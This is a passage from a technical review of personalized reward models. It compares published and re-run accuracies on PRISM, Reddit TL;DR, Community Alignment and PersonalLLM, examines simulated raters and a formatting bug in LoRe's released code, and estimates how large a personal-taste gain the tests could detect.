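Scores are in standard deviations above an average response. The adapted reward's lead is almost four times as large with 40 candidates as with two. Small differences in predictive accuracy can therefore matter more in use than they appear to in a table, as long as the reward stays accurate for the unusual responses that selection favours.

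### Reward models as raters

Hand-written features allow precise control, but some, such as the share of vowels, matter to few people. Reward models are more realistic stand-ins for raters because developers trained them on real people's choices. PersonalLLM has eight language models' responses to each of 10,402 prompts, with scores from ten reward models. Bose and colleagues gave each simulated rater a random mixture of those scores. They created 1,000 seen raters with 45 comparisons each and 1,000 unseen raters with nine each, and repeated the experiment 20 times. The table shows accuracy on unseen raters.

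| Method | Most diverse | Intermediate | Most uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 76.1% | 77.8% | 83.7% |
| Population reward | 86.4% | 87.2% | 93.1% |
| VPL | 86.5% | 84.1% | 92.8% |
| PAL | 86.5% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| LoRe | 93.3% | 93.6% | 96.1% |

Standard deviations are between 0.7 and 1.6 points, so LoRe's advantage is clear in all three settings. In the most diverse one, it makes about half as many errors as the population reward. VPL and PAL do no better than the population reward in any setting. Eldagla and colleagues later found a fault in LoRe's published code, but their description of it doesn't mention PersonalLLM, so it is unclear whether the fault affects these figures.

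Bose and colleagues draw the mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over weights that sum to one, and set the raters' diversity with its parameter α. In the most diverse setting, α is 0.001 and nearly every rater puts almost all weight on one reward model. The unseen raters are therefore close copies of ten types, each with about 100 seen raters. LoRe only has to identify which of the ten types a new rater belongs to, and nine error-free answers are often enough for that.

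Even the most uniform raters (α = 0.1) typically follow only about two reward models. Their squared weights have an expected sum of 0.55, compared with 0.10 for ten equal weights.

Results on PersonalLLM also depend heavily on how researchers select the pairs and build the raters. In the most diverse setting, the population reward was 86.4% accurate in Bose and colleagues' test and 90.5% accurate in Lee and colleagues', but it did no better than chance on Wang and colleagues' raters. Personal weights could therefore add at most about ten percentage points in one test and fifty in another. Accuracies from different papers on PersonalLLM are comparable only if the papers selected the pairs and built the raters in the same way.

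Barreto and colleagues ran a harder test in which the held-out rater was a reward model not used in training. With UltraFeedback, they used eight public reward models, training on seven and adapting to the eighth, and repeated this until each had been held out. They did the same with the ten reward models of PersonalLLM. Each held-out model provided 50 comparisons.

In most rounds, the reward-feature model matched or clearly beat both the population reward and the refitted rater-blind model, but it didn't beat them for every held-out reward model. The training data covered only seven or nine raters, so it may not contain the preferences that set a new rater apart.

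Barreto and colleagues also removed all pairs on which at most two reward models disagreed with the majority. With eight reward models, this leaves only five-to-three and four-to-four splits. A reward that always sided with the majority would agree with the average rater on at most 62.5% of these pairs, or 70% for PersonalLLM. The filter makes any advantage of personal weights easier to see but exaggerates how often that advantage would matter in practice.

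They expect larger gains with real people, because a reward model averages over many people, which smooths out their differences. But averaging also removes the inconsistency in each person's answers. Real raters could therefore have more distinctive tastes and still be harder to predict from 50 comparisons.

### Raters played by a language model

Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate the raters in PReF's experiments. Their Attributes dataset uses seven pairs of opposite traits, such as verbose and concise, or formal and informal. Each rater type combines two traits from different pairs, which gives 84 types. GPT-4o received a rater's two traits as an instruction, then chose between responses to the same 100 prompts. GPT-4o also wrote the responses, with instructions to show contrasting traits.

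Each trait belongs to 12 of the 84 types, so an unseen rater almost always combines two traits that some seen raters have separately. The test therefore covers new combinations of known tastes, which a weighted sum should handle well. It is also small, since Shenfeld and colleagues set aside 20% of the raters and 20% of the pairs, or about 17 raters with 20 pairs each.

The second dataset uses profiles in which PRISM participants described their values, background and preferred style of answer. GPT-4o was used to choose the response in each pair that the person would probably prefer, based on their profile. A smaller language model made the responses in each pair differ by revising a response from PRISM to suit a randomly chosen participant. The dataset has about 110,000 labels, none of them from the participants, on 2,262 prompts.

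With fewer than ten answers per new rater, PReF's AUC for predicting choices was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the population reward's. Shenfeld and colleagues also used the rewards to generate new responses and had a language model compare them with unpersonalized ones. PReF's win rate was over 25 points higher than the population reward's on Attributes and about ten points higher on PRISM.

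Another test compared PReF with a simpler form of personalization. PRISM participants had each written an instruction telling a language model how to behave. Responses that followed these instructions won 61.9% of comparisons with unpersonalized ones. PReF's responses won 76.7% after five answers and 80.2% after ten.

This comparison overstates what the five answers add. Since PReF was about ten points ahead of the population reward on PRISM, the population reward must have won roughly two thirds of its comparisons, which is more than the participants' own instructions did. Much of PReF's advantage over the instructions therefore comes from optimizing responses for what simulated raters generally like. PReF also learned from simulated raters' choices, whereas the participants wrote their instructions without knowing how GPT-4o would interpret their profiles.

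Shenfeld and colleagues took their procedure for simulating participants from PERSONA, an earlier project that found a high correlation between simulated and human judgements. A high overall correlation isn't enough for testing personal weights, because if most people prefer the same response in most pairs, a simulation can often agree with them while getting wrong where they differ from one another. A simulated rater can also be more consistent than the person who wrote its profile, since GPT-4o applies the same short description to every choice.

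### Planted preferences

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method can detect individual preferences that are known to be present, using the same 60 simulated raters as in their comparison of signed and non-negative weights. For each of 60 prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 had written one response at the high end and one at the low end of each of the ten concepts. The table shows accuracy on held-out prompts for one split of the data.

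| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 0.48 |
| One direction for the whole population | 0.52 |
| Direction fitted to the rater | 0.91 |
| True direction | 1.00 |

The rater's own direction beat another rater's by 0.33 here and by 0.40 on average over four random seeds. With enough data, a method can recover most of what distinguishes raters who differ this much. But the dataset has 14,400 comparisons, an average of 240 per rater, so the experiment doesn't show that five to fifty per rater would be enough.

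The method could also predict well without identifying the raters correctly. In a related experiment, Eldagla and colleagues varied how different the raters' true directions were. Only about half of the fitted directions were closer to their own rater's true direction than to any other rater's, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

A direction can predict choices well and still fail this check, because predictions depend only on how responses differ. If responses hardly vary along some direction, an error along it changes the angle between two reward directions but almost none of the predicted choices. Raters with similar tastes also make mostly the same choices, so their fitted directions are easy to confuse. Developers should be careful, then, about treating fitted weights as a description of a person, even when they predict that person's choices.

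In another experiment, Eldagla and colleagues planted a preference in real PRISM embeddings. They picked a random direction, removed the existing difference along it from each pair, and added a difference of fixed size. One group of raters liked this difference and the other disliked it. Each rater had 15 pairs. Without the planted difference, directions fitted to individual raters scored 54%, while a single direction for everyone scored 57%. When the planted difference was half as long as a typical difference between two responses, the individual directions scored 88%, while the single direction still scored 57%.

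Fifteen comparisons per rater can therefore be enough to find a personal preference, but the preference planted here was extremely strong. In an embedding of 4,096 numbers, a difference vector with no preferred direction has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. The planted difference was half the full length, about 32 times as large. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss weaker preferences, or preferences that the embedding represents differently.

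## Tests on real raters

Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so a test on real raters can only show whether personal weights predict held-out choices better than a population reward does. Most published tests use PRISM, Reddit TL;DR or Community Alignment. Early results were much more favourable to personal weights than later ones.

### Published gains and later re-runs

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on the 1,286 PRISM participants with at least six conversations, half seen and half unseen. Each unseen rater supplied about four comparisons for adaptation. They also tested it on the 40 Reddit TL;DR annotators with at least 50 labels. Twenty were seen raters with 100 comparisons each, and twenty were unseen raters with 50 each. They averaged the results over 20 random splits.

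Cai and colleagues repeated both tests with nearly the same design in *One Adapts to Any*. The table shows percentage accuracy on unseen raters.

| Method | PRISM, published | PRISM, re-run | Reddit TL;DR, published | Reddit TL;DR, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 57.3 | 59.5 | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| Population reward | 61.0 | 64.2 | 60.0 | 67.8 |
| VPL | 58.2 | 64.0 | 62.1 | 67.7 |
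| PAL | 59.0 | 61.4 | 64.9 | 65.9 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 63.1 | 66.2 | 68.6 |

On PRISM, LoRe beat the population reward by 10.0 points in the published test but trailed it by 1.1 points in the re-run. The published lead would be remarkable for four comparisons. Barreto and colleagues' simulated raters disagreed strongly and never made mistakes, yet their adapted model was still less accurate than the population reward after five comparisons.

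On Reddit TL;DR, LoRe's lead over the population reward shrank from 6.2 points to 0.8 because the population reward did much better in the re-run. In the published experiment, the population reward probably had too little data, with 2,000 comparisons from seen raters to fit 4,096 coefficients. When Bose and colleagues raised the number of comparisons to 3,000, its accuracy on unseen raters rose from 60.0% to 64.3%. LoRe's rose only from 66.2% to 66.7%, so its lead fell to 2.4 points. The 0.8-point lead in the re-run is smaller than LoRe's standard deviation of 1.2 points across splits.

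The re-run also included methods that don't use reward weights. Group Preference Optimization matched the population reward on PRISM, at 64.2%. SynthesizeMe, which Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues proposed in 2025, has a language model write a description of the rater from past choices and then judge responses with that description in its prompt. It scored 63.4% on PRISM without fine-tuning and 64.5% with it. Because the method is slow, Cai and colleagues tested it on only a quarter of each person's held-out comparisons, so the fine-tuned version's 0.3-point lead over the population reward means little.

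### How much Meta Reward Modeling gains

Meta Reward Modeling was the only method in the re-run that beat the population reward by more than half a point in every setting. Cai and colleagues ran it on embeddings from two pretrained reward models, Skywork-Reward V1 and V2, but ran most of the other methods only on V1. The best results therefore used both a new method and a better embedding.

| Model | PRISM | Reddit TL;DR, 100 comparisons per seen rater | Reddit TL;DR, 150 comparisons per seen rater |
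|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward V1, unchanged | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Skywork-Reward V2, unchanged | 60.1 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| Population reward on V1 | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Meta Reward Modeling on V1 | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Meta Reward Modeling on V2 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

On the same V1 embeddings, the method gains 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 to 1.3 on Reddit TL;DR. Switching to V2 adds another 0.3 to 0.6 points. A population reward fitted on V2 might gain as much from the switch, but Cai and colleagues don't include one. They report statistically significant improvements over the best baseline only for the V2 version.

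Even the gain on V1 may not come from personal weights, since nobody scored the learned starting weights on new raters without adapting them. The paper's single-component result comes close to this control, because with one component all raters get the same ranking unless the adaptation changes the sign of the weight, which a single small step will rarely do. Cai and colleagues found that adding a second component improved accuracy slightly and that further components made no noticeable difference, so any gain from personal weights is probably small.

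The standard deviations across splits also understate how uncertain these gains are, because every split of Reddit TL;DR reuses the same 40 people. Each person contributes about 3,750 labelled pairs, half of them for testing, but 40 people are too few to show that a one-point gain would hold for other raters.

### The formatting fault in LoRe's released code

Eldagla and colleagues used LoRe as a baseline and found an error in its public code that could explain why the published PRISM figures are so high. The preprocessing stores the chosen response as a string but the rejected response as a list. When the code inserts both into the template that the language model reads, the chosen response appears as ordinary prose, while the rejected response appears as a printed Python list, with square brackets, quotation marks and commas around the text.

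A reward can then pick the winner of every pair by penalizing brackets. Held-out pairs have the same formatting, so testing on new prompts or new people doesn't expose the error. All the components also converge on the embedding direction that detects the formatting, so none represents taste.

After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model's. Of the 12,999 conversation turns, they also removed 151 that had no rejected response. The original code had replaced each missing response with a pair of empty brackets.

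The fault affected PRISM, so Eldagla and colleagues had to discard their first PRISM embeddings and compute new ones. They don't mention Reddit TL;DR when describing the fault. Citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, they attribute the difference between the published accuracies and their own to this preprocessing error. That account is second-hand and includes no corrected figures for the original experiments.

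The error doesn't fully explain the published table. If every pair had contained the brackets, LoRe should have scored about 98% rather than 71%. The population reward uses the same embeddings and could have detected the brackets just as easily, but it scored 61%. The released code may differ from the code behind the published figures, or the error may have affected only some of the data. Either way, the 71.0% is not usable evidence for personal weights, because when Cai and colleagues re-ran LoRe on PRISM, it did no better than the population reward.

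Eldagla and colleagues found another error, in how the code extracts the pretrained reward model's scoring direction. The code loads the model without its final scoring layer and uses a column from an unrelated internal layer as the direction. This might be why the pretrained model scored lower in the published tests than in the re-runs, although the re-runs also used different splits.

### A population term and a personal deviation

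For their own analysis, Eldagla and colleagues write each rater's weights as

w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is common to everyone and δ_u is the rater's personal deviation. They call the method Reward Basis Decomposition. It learns w̄, all the deviations and the shared components together, with separate ridge penalties on the population's reward direction and on the deviations. Setting every δ_u to zero turns the fitted model into a population reward, so the resulting change in accuracy measures what the personal terms contribute.

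This comparison slightly favours the personal terms. The population weights were trained alongside the deviations, so they may be less accurate on their own than a population reward trained from scratch.

The main test used 200 English-speaking raters from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Eldagla and colleagues held out 20% of the conversation turns to choose the penalties and learning rate, and another 20% to test the models. They fitted models with 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 components, each with five random seeds. The full model was about 67% accurate, three percentage points better than the pretrained reward model. Including the personal deviations changed accuracy by 0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so essentially all of the improvement came from the shared weights.

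An overly strong penalty, which would hold every deviation near zero, does not seem to explain this result. None of the nine penalty strengths tested, from 0 to 16, gave a measurable gain, and even with no penalty the contribution stayed within noise of zero. Personal weights also showed no gain for the 141 raters with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

With five or more components, LoRe scored 3.2 points below the pretrained reward model on the same data. It predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones. Eight components have 32,768 coefficients, more than the roughly 27,000 comparisons in the training set, so without an effective penalty the model can largely memorize the answers. With one component, LoRe nearly matched the pretrained model.

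On PRISM, Eldagla and colleagues used data from 1,029 raters, with 15,754 held-out comparisons, about 15 per person. A rater's own reward direction predicted held-out choices no better than another rater's. If the penalty keeps all the deviations small, everyone's direction is nearly the same and the comparison can't show much of a difference. Otherwise, this would be a stronger negative result than failing to beat the population reward, since another rater's weights are usually an easier baseline. They tested different penalties and the most prolific raters on Community Alignment but not on PRISM, so the evidence there is thinner.

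### Adapting to new people in Community Alignment

Personal weights might still help a new rater, because the components and population weights are fixed and only that rater's deviation has to be learned. Eldagla and colleagues trained on 140 of the 200 raters and adapted to the other 60. The table gives accuracy in percent and the change from adaptation in percentage points, with the standard deviation of that change over three seeds.

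| Comparisons from the new rater | Population weights | Adapted weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adaptation never improved accuracy, but the losses are uncertain. With three seeds, a mean loss of 1.2 points with a standard deviation of 1.3 is compatible with no loss. The population weights were 2.9 points more accurate than the pretrained reward model on these unseen raters, nearly the same improvement as on the training raters.

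The table also shows why accuracy that rises with the number of comparisons doesn't prove that personal weights help. The adapted weights are 0.7 points more accurate after 50 comparisons than after five, but only because the early estimates are noisier. If a plot left out the population reward, this gain would look like successful personalization.

The losses at five and ten comparisons may be partly due to how the method applies its penalty. In training, Eldagla and colleagues average the logistic loss over comparisons instead of summing it. If they use the same objective to adapt to new raters, the penalty has the same weight relative to the average loss whether a rater gives five answers or fifty. A well-fitted normal prior has the most influence when there are few answers, so it should avoid these losses, but it wouldn't by itself produce a gain.

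Population directions fitted to different groups of raters gave similar predictions. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment raters into two halves and fitted a reward to each. The reward from one half predicted the other half's held-out choices with 67.0% accuracy, while that other half's own reward reached 67.2%. The two directions had a cosine of 0.37, but their scores for held-out pairs correlated at 0.92, because the directions differed mainly in ways that the responses hardly vary.

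The population reward didn't transfer as well between datasets. On a single split, a reward fitted on PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, below the pretrained model's 63.6% and well below the 70.5% of a reward fitted on Community Alignment. The two datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their participants, so the drop may have little to do with the participants. Developers should still fit the population reward on data that resembles what the new rater will see.

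### How large a personal difference the tests could miss

The lack of a gain may mean that raters have few stable differences, that the data are too sparse or noisy to reveal them, or that the embeddings don't represent them. A rough calculation shows what the number of comparisons can rule out.

Let s² be the variance of the shared reward difference across pairs of responses, and t² the variance of one rater's personal departure from it. With K components and n answers, a well-chosen prior recovers about a fraction

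r = t² / (t² + K/(nv))

of the personal variance, where v is the average of p(1 − p). If we replace the logistic function by a normal curve of similar shape, the noise in a choice has a variance of about 1.7² = 2.89. The accuracy of the fitted reward is then roughly

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, with ρ² = (s² + r t²)/(s² + t² + 2.89).

In the next table, K = 8, v = 0.2, and s² is chosen so that the population reward is 64% accurate, about the same as on PRISM. The entries are the expected gains from personal weights, in percentage points.

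| Personal variance | 5 answers | 15 answers | 50 answers | 135 answers | Weights known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter of the shared variance | under 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| equal to the shared variance | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 6.6 |

A test can only detect gains larger than its error. Two rewards differ in accuracy only on pairs where they predict different winners. If they disagree on a tenth of the pairs, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about √(0.1/N) for N held-out comparisons. This is 0.33 percentage points for the 9,010 held-out comparisons from Community Alignment, and 0.25 percentage points for PRISM.

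The median Community Alignment rater made 225 comparisons, of which about 135 are used for training. If personal tastes varied as much as the shared taste and the components could represent them, the gain would be about five points, which Eldagla and colleagues could not have missed. A personal variance a quarter as large would produce a gain of 0.7 points, which is about the smallest the test can detect. On PRISM, with about 15 answers per rater, the gain would be 0.1 points, and the test would almost certainly miss it.

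The results from the most prolific raters don't narrow this down much, because the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons provide about 1,850 held-out comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points.

Eldagla and colleagues planted a preference in PRISM's embeddings, which raised held-out accuracy from 54% to 83%. The figures were nearly the same when they planted it along the direction for confidence or fluency instead of a random direction. These results rule out a simple failure of the code. But even the weakest preference they planted was extremely strong, and making it eight times stronger barely changed accuracy. Planting weaker preferences would show where the method begins to fail.

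### Do raters differ in ways the embeddings represent?

The calculation assumes that the components include the directions in which people differ, but training on 200 raters may not have found them. The theory for linear components suggests that learning eight directions in a 4,096-dimensional embedding takes far more than 27,000 comparisons, and that weakly used directions take the most data. If one shared taste explains most choices, the other seven components may be mostly noise. Fitting personal weights to them would then not help, even for a rater with hundreds of comparisons.

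Training on many more of Community Alignment's roughly 15,000 participants would test this explanation. Eldagla and colleagues used only 200 to limit how many embeddings they had to compute.

The embeddings are another possible cause. LoRe, Meta Reward Modeling and Reward Basis Decomposition keep a pretrained Skywork reward model fixed and learn only how to combine its outputs. Skywork's developers trained it to give each response a single score for everyone, so it may have discarded information about tastes that differ between people, as the rater-blind model in Barreto and colleagues' simulations seemed to do.

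The planted preferences can't test this explanation, because Eldagla and colleagues define them as directions in the embedding. SynthesizeMe provides some evidence against it. It reads the responses as text, without the Skywork embeddings, yet it did no better than the population reward in Cai and colleagues' re-run on PRISM. But it had equally few answers per person, so this result can't distinguish the effect of poor embeddings from that of sparse data. A better test would use people who have each given hundreds of comparisons and train the whole language model together with the personal weights, as Barreto and colleagues did with simulated raters.

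Some differences between raters can be checked without an embedding. In Community Alignment, the longer response wins 50.8% of 66,540 held-out comparisons, and Eldagla and colleagues conclude that length doesn't predict preference. But the average would also be close to 50% if half the raters preferred longer responses and half preferred shorter ones. Counting how often each rater picks the longer response would distinguish these cases. For a rater with 225 comparisons and no preference about length, that share has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points, so a much wider spread across raters would show that their preferences differ.

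Reddit TL;DR would allow a similar check of personal weights. Each annotator has about 1,900 comparisons available for training, but the published tests use at most 150. Fitting an annotator's weights to all the available comparisons would show how much accuracy personal weights can add when data are plentiful. If they add only one percentage point, weights fitted to five to fifty comparisons can't add more.

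### Noise in the raters' own choices

The population reward leaves about a third of choices unexplained on both PRISM and Community Alignment. Some of these choices could reflect personal taste, and some could reflect inconsistency, which no reward model can predict.

Researchers could measure the inconsistency by asking people to judge the same pair twice. Suppose a rater prefers one response with probability p each time. The two answers then agree with probability

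c = p² + (1 − p)²,

and the best possible accuracy on that pair is the larger of p and 1 − p, which equals (1 + √(2c − 1))/2. If people repeat their choice 70% of the time, even perfect knowledge of their tastes can't predict more than 82% of their choices. If they repeat it only 56% of the time, the limit is 67%, and a population reward with that accuracy would leave nothing to gain. Both limits hold for averages over many pairs as well, because the formula is concave in c.

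These datasets could therefore contain large personal differences only if raters are reasonably consistent. Asking raters the same questions again would be an easier way to check that than training another reward model, although raters who remember their first answers would seem more consistent than they are.

Together, the tests make large individual differences along well-learned directions unlikely in the Community Alignment sample. They don't rule out smaller differences, or tastes that the Skywork embeddings don't capture. The PRISM data are sparse enough to explain the lack of a gain, whatever the participants' preferences. Eldagla and colleagues also limit their conclusion to what their method can recover from these data and embeddings.

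### PReF's study with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether people like responses chosen with their own weights. They recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT with a background in science or engineering. Each volunteer saw two responses to each of 30 prompts and picked the better one, or neither. PReF chose the first 15 pairs to learn the volunteer's weights. The other 15 prompts were random, and for each the volunteer compared a personalized response with one from GPT-4o. The volunteers didn't know the questions had two purposes.

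The components came from the Attributes dataset, so the study also tested whether components learned entirely from simulated raters are useful for real people.

Shenfeld and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o, so they had it write many revisions of its ordinary response, each with a random pair of traits. They then used each volunteer's fitted reward to choose a revision for that volunteer. Personalized responses won 67% of the comparisons, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6% and ties counted in the win rate.

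This win rate doesn't separate personal taste from general improvement. The personalized response had gone through an extra revision, which might have made it better for anyone. It also had the highest reward in a large pool, while the baseline was a single response. Some responses in the pool were revised to be rude, unengaging or uncertain, which few people want in an assistant, and a reward fitted to all the volunteers together would have avoided those too. In the simulated PRISM test, the population reward won roughly two thirds of its comparisons with unpersonalized responses, about the same share as PReF won here.

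The results varied a lot between volunteers. The 28 volunteers made 15 comparisons each, or 420 in total. If these were independent and everyone had the same chance of preferring the personalized response, the 95% interval would extend about 4.5 points either way, less than half the reported 9.6. If Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the interval from each person's win rate, those win rates had a standard deviation of about 26 points, compared with the 12 or so that chance alone would produce. In their histogram, which covers 25 participants rather than the 28 in the text, some people chose the personalized response almost every time and others were close to indifferent.

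Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their small set of traits offered the indifferent group nothing better than the baseline. But the spread could also arise without successful personalization. If every volunteer had received the same concise, informal revisions, those who like that style would have almost always chosen them, and others would not have.

The researchers could easily add the missing control by selecting three revisions for each prompt from the same pool: one with the volunteer's own weights, one with the average weights of the other volunteers, and one with another volunteer's weights. All three would have gone through the same extra revision and the same amount of selection. If volunteers preferred the revision chosen with their own weights to the one chosen with the average weights, the 15 answers would have provided useful information about their individual preferences.
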